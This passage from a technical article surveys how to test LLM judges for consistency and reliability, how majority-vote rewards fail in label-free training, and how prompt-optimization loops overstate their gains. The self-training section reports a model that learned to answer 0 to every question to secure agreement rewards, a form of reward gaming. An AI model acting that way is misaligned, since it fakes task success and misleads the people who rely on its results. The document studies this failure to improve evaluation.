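| Preference cycles | Every pairing of three or more answers | Share of triples that form a cycle | Verdicts that fit no ranking |
| Cross-judge comparison | The same items, given to different judges | Agreement or kappa for each pair of judges | Errors that the judges don't share |
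| Relabelling | An item that the annotator labelled earlier | Share of labels that match | Carelessness, unclear instructions or drifting standards |

If two verdicts on the same item conflict, at least one is wrong unless the item is a toss-up, but both can still be wrong even if they agree.

### Repeating a judgement

If a judge's mistakes are random, a developer can estimate its accuracy from how often its verdicts match across two runs. As with the two annotators earlier, an 82% match on yes-or-no questions would mean that the judge is right 90% of the time. The calculation fails if the judge makes the same mistakes on every run, because its verdicts will then match even when they are wrong.

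The result also depends on the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A low temperature can hide how close a verdict was, since a judge that accepts an answer in 55% of runs at temperature 1 may accept it every time at temperature 0.

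Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges at temperature 0. Average agreement between runs was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert comparisons, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. They recommend at least three runs with response caching switched off, because returning a stored verdict makes any judge look consistent.

People remember what they labelled, so a developer has to wait before repeating an item and mix it in with new ones. How often annotators repeat their own labels helps to explain why they disagree with each other. Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of items. If each gives the same label 95% of the time when shown an item again, they are probably applying different standards, and clearer instructions may help. If each does so only 80% of the time, slips and ambiguous items could account for all of the disagreement.

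### Swapping the order of two answers

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and the verdict changes for 20 of them. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times in all 20 pairs, the first position wins 60% of the 200 verdicts. If it picks the answer shown first both times in 10 of those pairs and the answer shown second both times in the other 10, each position wins half. A developer should therefore report both the share of changed verdicts and the share of wins for each position.

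Recent measurements vary widely. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers containing advertisements. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used two sets of long texts, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used 1,120 pairs of answers.

| Study | Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order |
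|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench | Median of 16 | 9% |
| Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench | Median of 16 | 17% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Mean of eight | 31.4% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge*, WP-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge*, MA | GPT-5.2 | 55.6% |
| *Are We on the Right Way* | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| *Are We on the Right Way* | Llama3-8B | 76.2% |

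The studies count ties differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But a judge that chose by coin flip would pick the same position in both orders half the time, so random error alone can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 78.7%.

Judges often change more of their verdicts on harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, which is harder, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

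A model's position bias can also differ greatly between tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons of news article summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the share of wins the same model gave to the first position was only 4 percentage points from half. Developers therefore have to run the test on the task where they will use the judge.

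The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves fewer decisive verdicts. A reward model that scores each answer separately has no order effect.

### Preference cycles

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits its verdicts. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that flipped coins would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

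Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four judges to compare summaries from eight systems for each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples of summaries per document. On coherence, the share of triples that were cycles ranged from 0.8% for Llama-3.1-70B to 4.1% for Mistral-Small-3.1. Yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and the worst document had 17 cycles among its 56 triples. On fluency, two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle when Llama was the judge.

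Gupta and Kumar then tried to repair the verdicts by reversing as few as possible until no cycles remained. Compared with counting wins, this moved one judge's ranking of the eight systems closer to the human ranking and another's further away, each by a single pair of systems. Agreement with the human ranking was unchanged for the other two judges. Gupta and Kumar suggest using cycles to find documents that need human attention, rather than to repair verdicts.

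Other judges and tasks give higher rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's, because *LFQA-HP-1M* treats some triples as untestable.

A preference cycle can arise without anyone making a mistake. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters, whose rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single judge that weighs accuracy, clarity and tone could produce the same cycle. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses cycles to filter out unreliable AI feedback before training, and notes that its guarantees require most cycles to come from random error.

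### Close pairs and distant pairs

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that these tests make many judges look worse than they are. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, an answer whose quality is higher by 0.1 wins 52% of comparisons, and one whose quality is higher by 3 wins 95%. A changed verdict is therefore unsurprising when two answers are close in quality, but strong evidence of a mistake when they are far apart. Most changed verdicts and cycles involve close pairs, where mistakes have little effect on the overall ranking.

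One study tested six small judges on 200 reading texts that teachers had compared for difficulty, and on 200 student essays with human grades. On the reading texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma chose the first text whenever it was unsure, and counting those verdicts as ties left enough good verdicts to rank the texts.

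Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, overall consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. Consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated with accuracy at 0.90. But Brocai and Becker used the human ratings to identify those pairs, so the statistic that best predicted accuracy needs trusted labels.

Brocai and Becker's argument is also weaker for optimization than for ranking varied texts. Best-of-n selection and the later stages of prompt search compare outputs of similar quality, and a judge that changes most of its verdicts on such pairs gives little basis for choosing between them. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the compared systems perform similarly.

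### Separating the judge from the items

If a judge's scores vary, the cause could be the judge or the answers. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates both together. In an exam, it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of results. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the answers in the place of the students and different versions of the judge's prompt in the place of the exam questions. Their February 2026 study uses the graded response model, in which answer $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ with probability

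$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the answer's quality as this judge perceives it, which is the same for every version $p$ of the prompt. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ measures how strict that version is, and $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply its scores respond to quality. Suppose $\alpha_p$ is 2 and an answer's quality is 0.5. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0, the answer gets at least a 4 in 73% of cases. If the threshold is 1, that falls to 27%. In this model, the difference comes from the wording, because quality is fixed across versions.

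Choi and colleagues compared each original prompt with three altered versions. One had typos in five words, another had extra line breaks, and the third replaced five words with synonyms. They tested seven judges on 20 criteria for summaries, dialogues, assistant responses and images.

They measured sensitivity to wording with a coefficient of variation, $C_V$. For each version, they took the answers with the same score and measured how much the estimated quality varied among them. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of this quantity across the versions, divided by its mean, and they accept values up to 0.10. A second statistic, marginal reliability, is the share of variation that reflects differences in quality instead of uncertainty in the estimates:

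$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance of that estimate. They require at least 0.70.

| Judge and criterion | $C_V$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fluency of summaries | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fluency of summaries | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 |
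| Gemini 2.5 Flash, visual quality of edited images | 1.14 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o met both requirements on 6 of the 20 criteria, and no judge met them on any of the image criteria. According to Choi and colleagues, a high $C_V$ with good reliability suggests a problem with the prompt, while low reliability suggests a problem with the model itself. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's $C_V$ for dialogue naturalness from 0.28 to 0.01. However, adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini less stable on all five dialogue criteria. Replacing a 3-point scale with a 5-point one raised GPT-4o's reliability on naturalness from 0.57 to 0.95.

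Low reliability can also come from the items being judged. All seven judges had reliability scores between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a dialogue response was understandable, a yes-or-no criterion. If nearly every response in the set is understandable, the judges have little variation in quality to detect.

$C_V$ also doesn't detect when a change in wording shifts all the scores equally. If a new version of the prompt raised every score by one point without reaching the top of the scale, the same answers would still share a score, so $C_V$ wouldn't change. The thresholds would shift instead. This does no harm if the developer keeps one prompt throughout, but comparing scores from two versions would be wrong.

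### How unreliability limits validity

Random errors weaken the correlation between a judge's scores and trusted labels. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula from 1904 gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{judge}}\,\rho_{\text{labels}}}$$

The two $\rho$ terms are the reliabilities of the scores and the labels, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the scores and labels would have without random error. The formula assumes that their errors are independent. If the judge's reliability is 0.70 and the labels' is 0.80, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.75, even if the judge and the annotators value exactly the same things.

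Averaging repeated scores raises the highest possible correlation. If the errors are random and independent, the average of three scores from this judge has a reliability of about 0.88, which raises the limit to 0.84. Averaging doesn't help if the judge returns the same score each time.

High reliability removes this limit but doesn't make the true correlation high. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict on every run, in both orders and with any wording of the prompt. It produces no cycles, because lengths always form a ranking. Its reliability is 1, but its scores may have nothing to do with quality, and a system trained against it would learn to write longer answers.

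Choi and colleagues found a case of reliability without validity. Their judges were most reliable on images, with $\rho$ between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation with human ratings was close to zero on images and between 0.2 and 0.5 on text.

A developer who suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can test for it without trusted labels. Norman and colleagues correlated the verdicts of 21 judges with the difference in length between the two answers being compared, and every correlation was below 0.011. They used only one prompt format, so judges could still favour longer answers under other instructions.

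### What judges can reveal without trusted labels

Comparing several judges can reveal how accurate they are, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, each is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and their errors are independent. For judges with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the agreement rate $A_{12}$ satisfies

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

With three judges, there are three such equations. If two of the judges agree on 82% of answers and each agrees with the third on 74%, the accuracies are 90%, 90% and 80%. Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% fit equally well, so the developer must also assume that the judges do better than chance. If all three judges make the same mistake on 20% of answers and no others, they always agree, and solving the equations gives an accuracy of 100% instead of the correct 80%.

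Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask whether judges' scores alone can at least rank systems correctly. They represent each system, and each judge's typical behaviour, as points in a geometric space. For yes-or-no scores, that space is a line. One point marks how often the judge accepts bad answers, and another marks how often it accepts good ones. A system's acceptance rate lies between them, and is closer to the second point when more of the system's answers are good.

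Suppose a judge accepts 60% of one system's answers and 70% of another's. If the judge is perfect, those are the true shares of good answers. If it accepts all good answers and half the bad ones, the true shares are 20% and 40%. The second system is better in both cases, but we don't know by how much, or how good either system is. Acceptance rates rank systems correctly if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. Vossler and colleagues call the second condition strong constancy.

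Optimization can break that condition by making a system's bad answers more persuasive. The judge may then accept more answers after training even though fewer are good, as in the earlier example of relabelling a trained system's answers. Without trusted labels, the developer would see only that the judge accepts more answers.

With three or more score levels, strong constancy is no longer enough, even with unlimited data. The space for three levels is a triangle, and different judges can produce the same scores while implying opposite rankings. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 3:

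| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | True average if the judge is perfect | True average if half the answers that deserve a 2 get a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 40, 10, 50 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| System Y | 35, 30, 35 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

X is better if the judge is perfect, and Y is better if the judge is harsh towards average answers. Determining which is true requires trusted labels or outside knowledge of the judge.

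Vossler and colleagues suggest varying the assumptions about the judge and checking whether the ranking changes. They ranked 19 models on three benchmarks using two weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and used existing judges and systems on two others. Allowing the judge's error rates to differ greatly between systems hardly changed the rankings on three of the five benchmarks, where the correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test.

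They also calculated 95% intervals for each system's rank, averaging over many possible judges, and compared them with bootstrap intervals, which count only sampling error. These are the shares of intervals that contained the true rank:

| Benchmark | Including uncertainty about the judge | Sampling error only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| MMLU Pro | 100% | 47.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 73.7% | 36.8% |
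| SummEval | 91.7% | 72.9% |

The wider intervals were much better but still fell well short of 95% on Omni-MATH.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) searches for better prompts without labeled data. A judge compares the outputs of two prompts at a time, in random order, and the search keeps the prompt that beats the most others. This rule picks a leader even when the verdicts contain cycles. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the search beat other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks.

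On a geometry task, however, the judge was barely better than chance at choosing between two different answers. The search reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 43.4% without a special prompt, but this was 11.4 percentage points lower than when labels were used to make the final choice. In a separate test with 20 prompts, the search's leading prompt stayed around sixth to eighth place by actual accuracy, however many rounds the search ran. Wu and colleagues needed the correct answers to discover this. A stronger judge, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, chose much more accurately on the geometry task.

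Agreement between judges can also help select training data. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) collected several automatic labels for each step of a model's reasoning about biology. It scored each step by how much its labels agreed and how much the labels agreed on 20 similar steps, then used the two scores to sort the steps into four groups. It chose training examples so that the four groups were about equally common, because the steps with the most agreement were often trivial.

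### When agreement becomes the reward

If a language model answers a question many times, the most common answer is often right. Since 2025, researchers who have no correct answers to train on have had the model generate perhaps 32 answers to each problem and rewarded the ones that match the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) does this throughout reinforcement learning, on the expectation that it will help as long as the majority answer is better than the model's typical answer.

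On a problem where the majority is right, this reward has a Youden's J of 1, because it accepts every correct answer and nothing else. Where the majority is wrong, it rejects every correct answer, and J is negative. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why generating more answers can't fix this. For a question with two possible answers, let $q$ be the chance that a single answer is correct. The chance $V$ that a vote among $m$ answers misses the model's most likely answer satisfies

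$$V \le e^{-2m(q-1/2)^2}$$

If $q$ is 0.6, a vote among 33 answers is wrong about 12% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 2%. If $q$ is 0.4, the same votes are wrong about 88% and 98% of the time, so adding answers makes the vote more stable but also more likely to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues make training more cautious on problems where the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best competing label-free method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It can't detect when a confident majority is wrong, which they say is generally impossible without outside information.

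Longer training runs often start well and then fail. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that training on a model's own signals succeeds early and then collapses. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics using majority votes and, for comparison, correct answers. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy didn't rise with it.

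The usual explanation is that training reinforces whatever answer the model already gives most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a wrong majority answer earns the reward, becomes more common in the next round and then wins by a larger margin. Wrong majorities are also much more common on harder problems.

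A model can also learn to agree with itself without solving the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. The model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose should be dissolved, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Every attempt gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward. Giving the same answer to every question is an easy way to guarantee this agreement. The proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* doesn't explain why one answer spread to unrelated problems, because it considers one problem at a time.

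*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that training on incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning, much as random rewards raised one Qwen model's mathematics score. It also finds that small datasets prevent collapse, and it recommends training on the test problems as a safe use.

Other safeguards are meant to make the vote harder to exploit. *Tool Verification* gives more weight to answers that an external tool supports. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one method that checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and another that compares answers to related questions. *ConsistRM* (2026) applies the idea to reward models that learn from their own verdicts. It combines current verdicts with those from earlier rounds so that the training labels change less abruptly. The survey notes that such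 methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

Some developers reward a judge for correctness as well as consistency. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a judge for correct verdicts and adds a further reward for giving the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. A judge that always chose the longer answer would earn the consistency reward but lose the correctness reward whenever the shorter answer was better.

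## Confirming gains on held-out labels during optimization

Accuracy on a random sample of correctly labelled items is right on average, but when a developer uses it to choose between candidates, the winner's score tends to be too high. Suppose a developer wants a better instruction for a model that sorts questions into categories, and has 16 questions with trusted labels. A language model proposes four rewrites of the current instruction. The developer scores each rewrite on the 16 questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The developer then repeats the process from the new instruction, usually with the same 16 questions. Many tools that automatically improve prompts, agents or programs select candidates this way.

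The rewrite with the highest score probably had good luck on the 16 questions, so its score is likely too high (the winner's curse). Reusing the questions lets this luck build up, because each new instruction's score also depends partly on how well it happens to suit them.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measure the problem in two ways. The inflation of an instruction is its score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out items. The overstatement of a gain is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items. Suppose the original instruction scores 55% on the selection set and 50% on held-out items, and the final instruction scores 75% and 60%. The final instruction's inflation is 15 points. The loop reports a gain of 20 points, but the gain on held-out items is 10, so the overstatement is 10 points. The other 5 points of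 inflation were there from the start because the selection set was easier than average.

### How far the best score overstates a gain

The incumbent is the instruction currently in use. For candidate $k$, let $\Delta_k$ be its true accuracy minus the incumbent's. The developer estimates this from $n$ items:

$$\hat\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_k(x_i) - r_0(x_i)\big]$$

Here $r_k(x_i)$ is 1 if the candidate answers item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $r_0$ is the same for the incumbent. Only items that exactly one of them answers correctly affect the sum. If such items make up a share $q$ of the task, the noise variance per item is $v = q - \Delta_k^2$, and the variance of the estimate is $v/n$. In Hu and Tang's experiments, $v$ was roughly 0.03 to 0.2.

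Their model splits the measured effect into three parts:

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

The true effects $\Delta_k$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The error $c$ is the same for every candidate because we compare them all with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, every candidate looks better than it is. The error $\eta_k$, with variance $e_\eta^2$, is specific to candidate $k$.

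The shared error doesn't affect which candidate comes first. The ranking depends on $\Delta_k + \eta_k$, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$. The highest of $K$ draws from a bell curve lies on average $\kappa_K$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's measured effect is therefore $\sigma\kappa_K$ above that of the average candidate. Only a share $s^2/\sigma^2$ of this lead is real. On fresh items, $c$ averages zero, so the expected overstatement is the rest of the lead:

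$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Delta_{\text{best}} - \Delta_{\text{best}}\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Suppose the candidates are all equally good, so $s = 0$, and their own noise has a variance of 0.05 per item. The formula reduces to $\kappa_K\sqrt{0.05/n}$:

| Selection items | Overstatement, best of 4 (points) | Overstatement, best of 16 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
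| 64 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Reducing the overstatement to a quarter of its size requires 16 times as many items. The overstatement is also smaller when the candidates truly differ. If their true effects vary as much as the noise does with 16 items, the highest-scoring of four candidates scores about 8.1 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead is real.

The loop also discards any winner that doesn't beat the incumbent, which inflates the accepted gains further. Suppose a candidate is truly 5.6 points worse than the incumbent, and the standard error of the comparison is also 5.6 points. The candidate will come out ahead 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear 2.9 points better on average, an overstatement of 8.5 points.

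### How large a gain to require

Greedy acceptance keeps any candidate that scores higher. It works well if proposals are as likely to help as to harm, but in Hu and Tang's experiments most of them did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average. Using a stronger model to write the proposals changed these figures little.

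If most proposals are harmful, a small measured gain is probably noise. The best estimate of a candidate's true effect therefore lies between its measured effect and the average effect of such proposals. When the candidates share no error and the noise variance is $e^2 = v/n$, this estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \hat\Delta_k] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\hat\Delta_k - \mu)$$

It is positive only if the measured gain exceeds the Bayes threshold:

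$$\hat\Delta_k > \tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Hu and Tang estimated that, for one of their models, later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points with a standard deviation of 7.1. With a noise variance of 0.1 per item, the threshold is 11.7 points for 16 items and 0.7 points for 256. The threshold in items, $-\mu v/s^2$, doesn't depend on $n$, so in both cases the candidate needs at least two more correct answers than the incumbent.

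When candidates do share an error, the full rule also uses their average. If all four beat the incumbent by a similar margin, the incumbent probably scored low on those items by chance, and the rule discounts part of the gain. To use either version, a developer needs values for $\mu$ and $s$, which usually requires a pilot with a large labelled set. The rule also accounts only for the next step, not for how accepting a candidate affects later ones.

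### Tests for accepting a change

A developer without a pilot can use a significance test instead. McNemar's test uses only the items where exactly one of the two instructions is right. If the instructions are equally good, each of those items is equally likely to favor either one. A candidate that wins all five of five such items has a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, and passes at the 5% level, but one that wins four out of four doesn't. With 16 items in total, a candidate therefore has to score at least 31 percentage points higher than the incumbent.

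If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, the test accepts it at most 5% of the time, as long as the developer picks the candidate before seeing its scores and tests it on fresh items. If the developer tests the best of four candidates on the same items used to pick it, the error rate can reach 20%. Requiring a p-value below 1.25% would bring the limit back to 5%, but only for one round. Over 20 rounds, even a test that meets its 5% limit each time can accept one useless change on average.

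Select-then-confirm splits the items in half. The developer picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. Because the developer didn't use the second half to choose the candidate, it gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's gain. A candidate no better than the incumbent can still pass almost half the time, because any positive difference is enough. Splitting also leaves fewer items for each step, and the estimate stops being unbiased once the developer has used the confirming half to choose an earlier incumbent.

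PACE, another method from 2026, lets the developer check the result after every item. As Hu and Tang describe it, the test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate at each item where the two instructions differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The developer accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. When the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid because this guarantee holds whenever the developer stops. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false pass.

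Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, which rarely happens with 16 items. Like McNemar's test, PACE loses its guarantee when the developer first picks the best of several candidates on the same items or when the items have influenced earlier decisions.

### What reuse does to later comparisons

When a selection set is reused, an incumbent's lucky score makes it harder for every new candidate to win. Suppose the incumbent scores 6 points too high because it happens to suit the selected items. A candidate that is truly 4 points better but has no such luck will appear 2 points worse. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, but it also helps keep an incumbent that won partly by luck. The effect is weaker if later candidates share the incumbent's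 luck, as close rewrites may.

Hu and Tang compared the formula with real loops using 72 changes that loops accepted in their first round, when the items were still fresh. They took $\mu$ and $s$ from a separate pilot. On average, observed and predicted overstatement were 9.1 and 9.0 points with 16 items, 3.2 and 3.8 with 64, and 0.1 and 1.3 with 256. Individual settings matched less well. For example, for one model and task with 16 items, the observed value was 1.9 points and the prediction was 5.9.

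In later rounds with 16 items, the measured gain from each accepted change was 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. This is consistent with lock-in, though Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause. The smaller errors still added up, and the incumbent's measured gain over the starting instruction was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after ten.

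Drawing new items for every round would avoid the build-up, but it can make the loop accept more bad changes. Hu and Tang tried it on one task with 64 items and three runs per method. The loops with new items accepted 33 changes, of which 39% were harmful, compared with 16 changes and 25% for the loops that reused their items. The loops with new items also improved held-out accuracy less, by 14.4 points compared with 21.3. With so few runs, the difference in harmful changes could be due to chance.

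### The preregistered study

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and a plan before starting a larger study. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four proposals per round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers ran each combination of setting and acceptance rule eight times, always starting from a one-sentence instruction, and measured true performance on 600 held-out items. The example mistakes shown to the models came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

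Greedy acceptance gave these results, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Inflation: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

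Inflation fell in every setting as the selection set grew. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 items lowered inflation by about 15 points in three settings and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The effect of a larger selection set on true performance depended on the task. It improved the held-out gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 points for the larger one, but the improvement on GSM8K was only 1.6 points and could easily be chance. In earlier exploratory runs, loops with 16 items had made the small model 5.4 points worse on Banking77. This loss didn't recur in the later runs, where held-out accuracy barely changed even though scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points.

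The last two hypotheses concerned acceptance rules. Each rule had 32 runs with 16 items, and harmful changes are those that lowered held-out accuracy:

| Rule | Changes accepted | Harmful | Average held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Bayes rule with pilot | 50 | 15 | 5.0 |
| McNemar's test, 5% level | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |

No stricter rule beat greedy acceptance. The Bayes rule ended 2.1 points behind (95% interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind. Neither overall difference was significant. McNemar's test avoided every harmful change, but it also rejected most of the large early improvements on TREC. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement from the Bayes rule, so it could have missed a smaller one.

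The Bayes rule had looked better in tests of single decisions that drew fresh sets of 16 items. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the Bayes rule raised it by 0.28. The rule did so mainly by accepting 8% of changes instead of 44%, and more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. In a whole run, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance cautious, leaving a stricter rule less harm to prevent. The pilot can also give misleading estimates of $\mu$ and $s$, and the Bayes rule did worst on GSM8K, where those estimates came from a single run.

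Reported gains were also overstated with newer models. Hu and Tang gave Qwen3.5-4B an already competent instruction, which left less room for real improvement. With 16 items, the loops' reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined figures as exploratory.

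### Overfitting in prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are widely used tools for improving prompts. GEPA uses a language model to rewrite the prompt based on mistakes on small batches of training examples. It keeps a pool of candidates and returns the one that scores best on the validation set, which is its selection set. MIPROv2 generates a fixed list of instructions at the start, then uses a statistical search to find the one that scores best on the validation set.

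Hu and Tang ran both tools five times in each condition and scored the prompts they returned on 600 held-out items. Gains are in percentage points:

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
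| GEPA from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On Banking77, MIPROv2 reported an improvement with 16 items but returned a prompt slightly worse than the original. In three of its ten 16-item runs across the two tasks, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and the tool kept the first, which was the original prompt.

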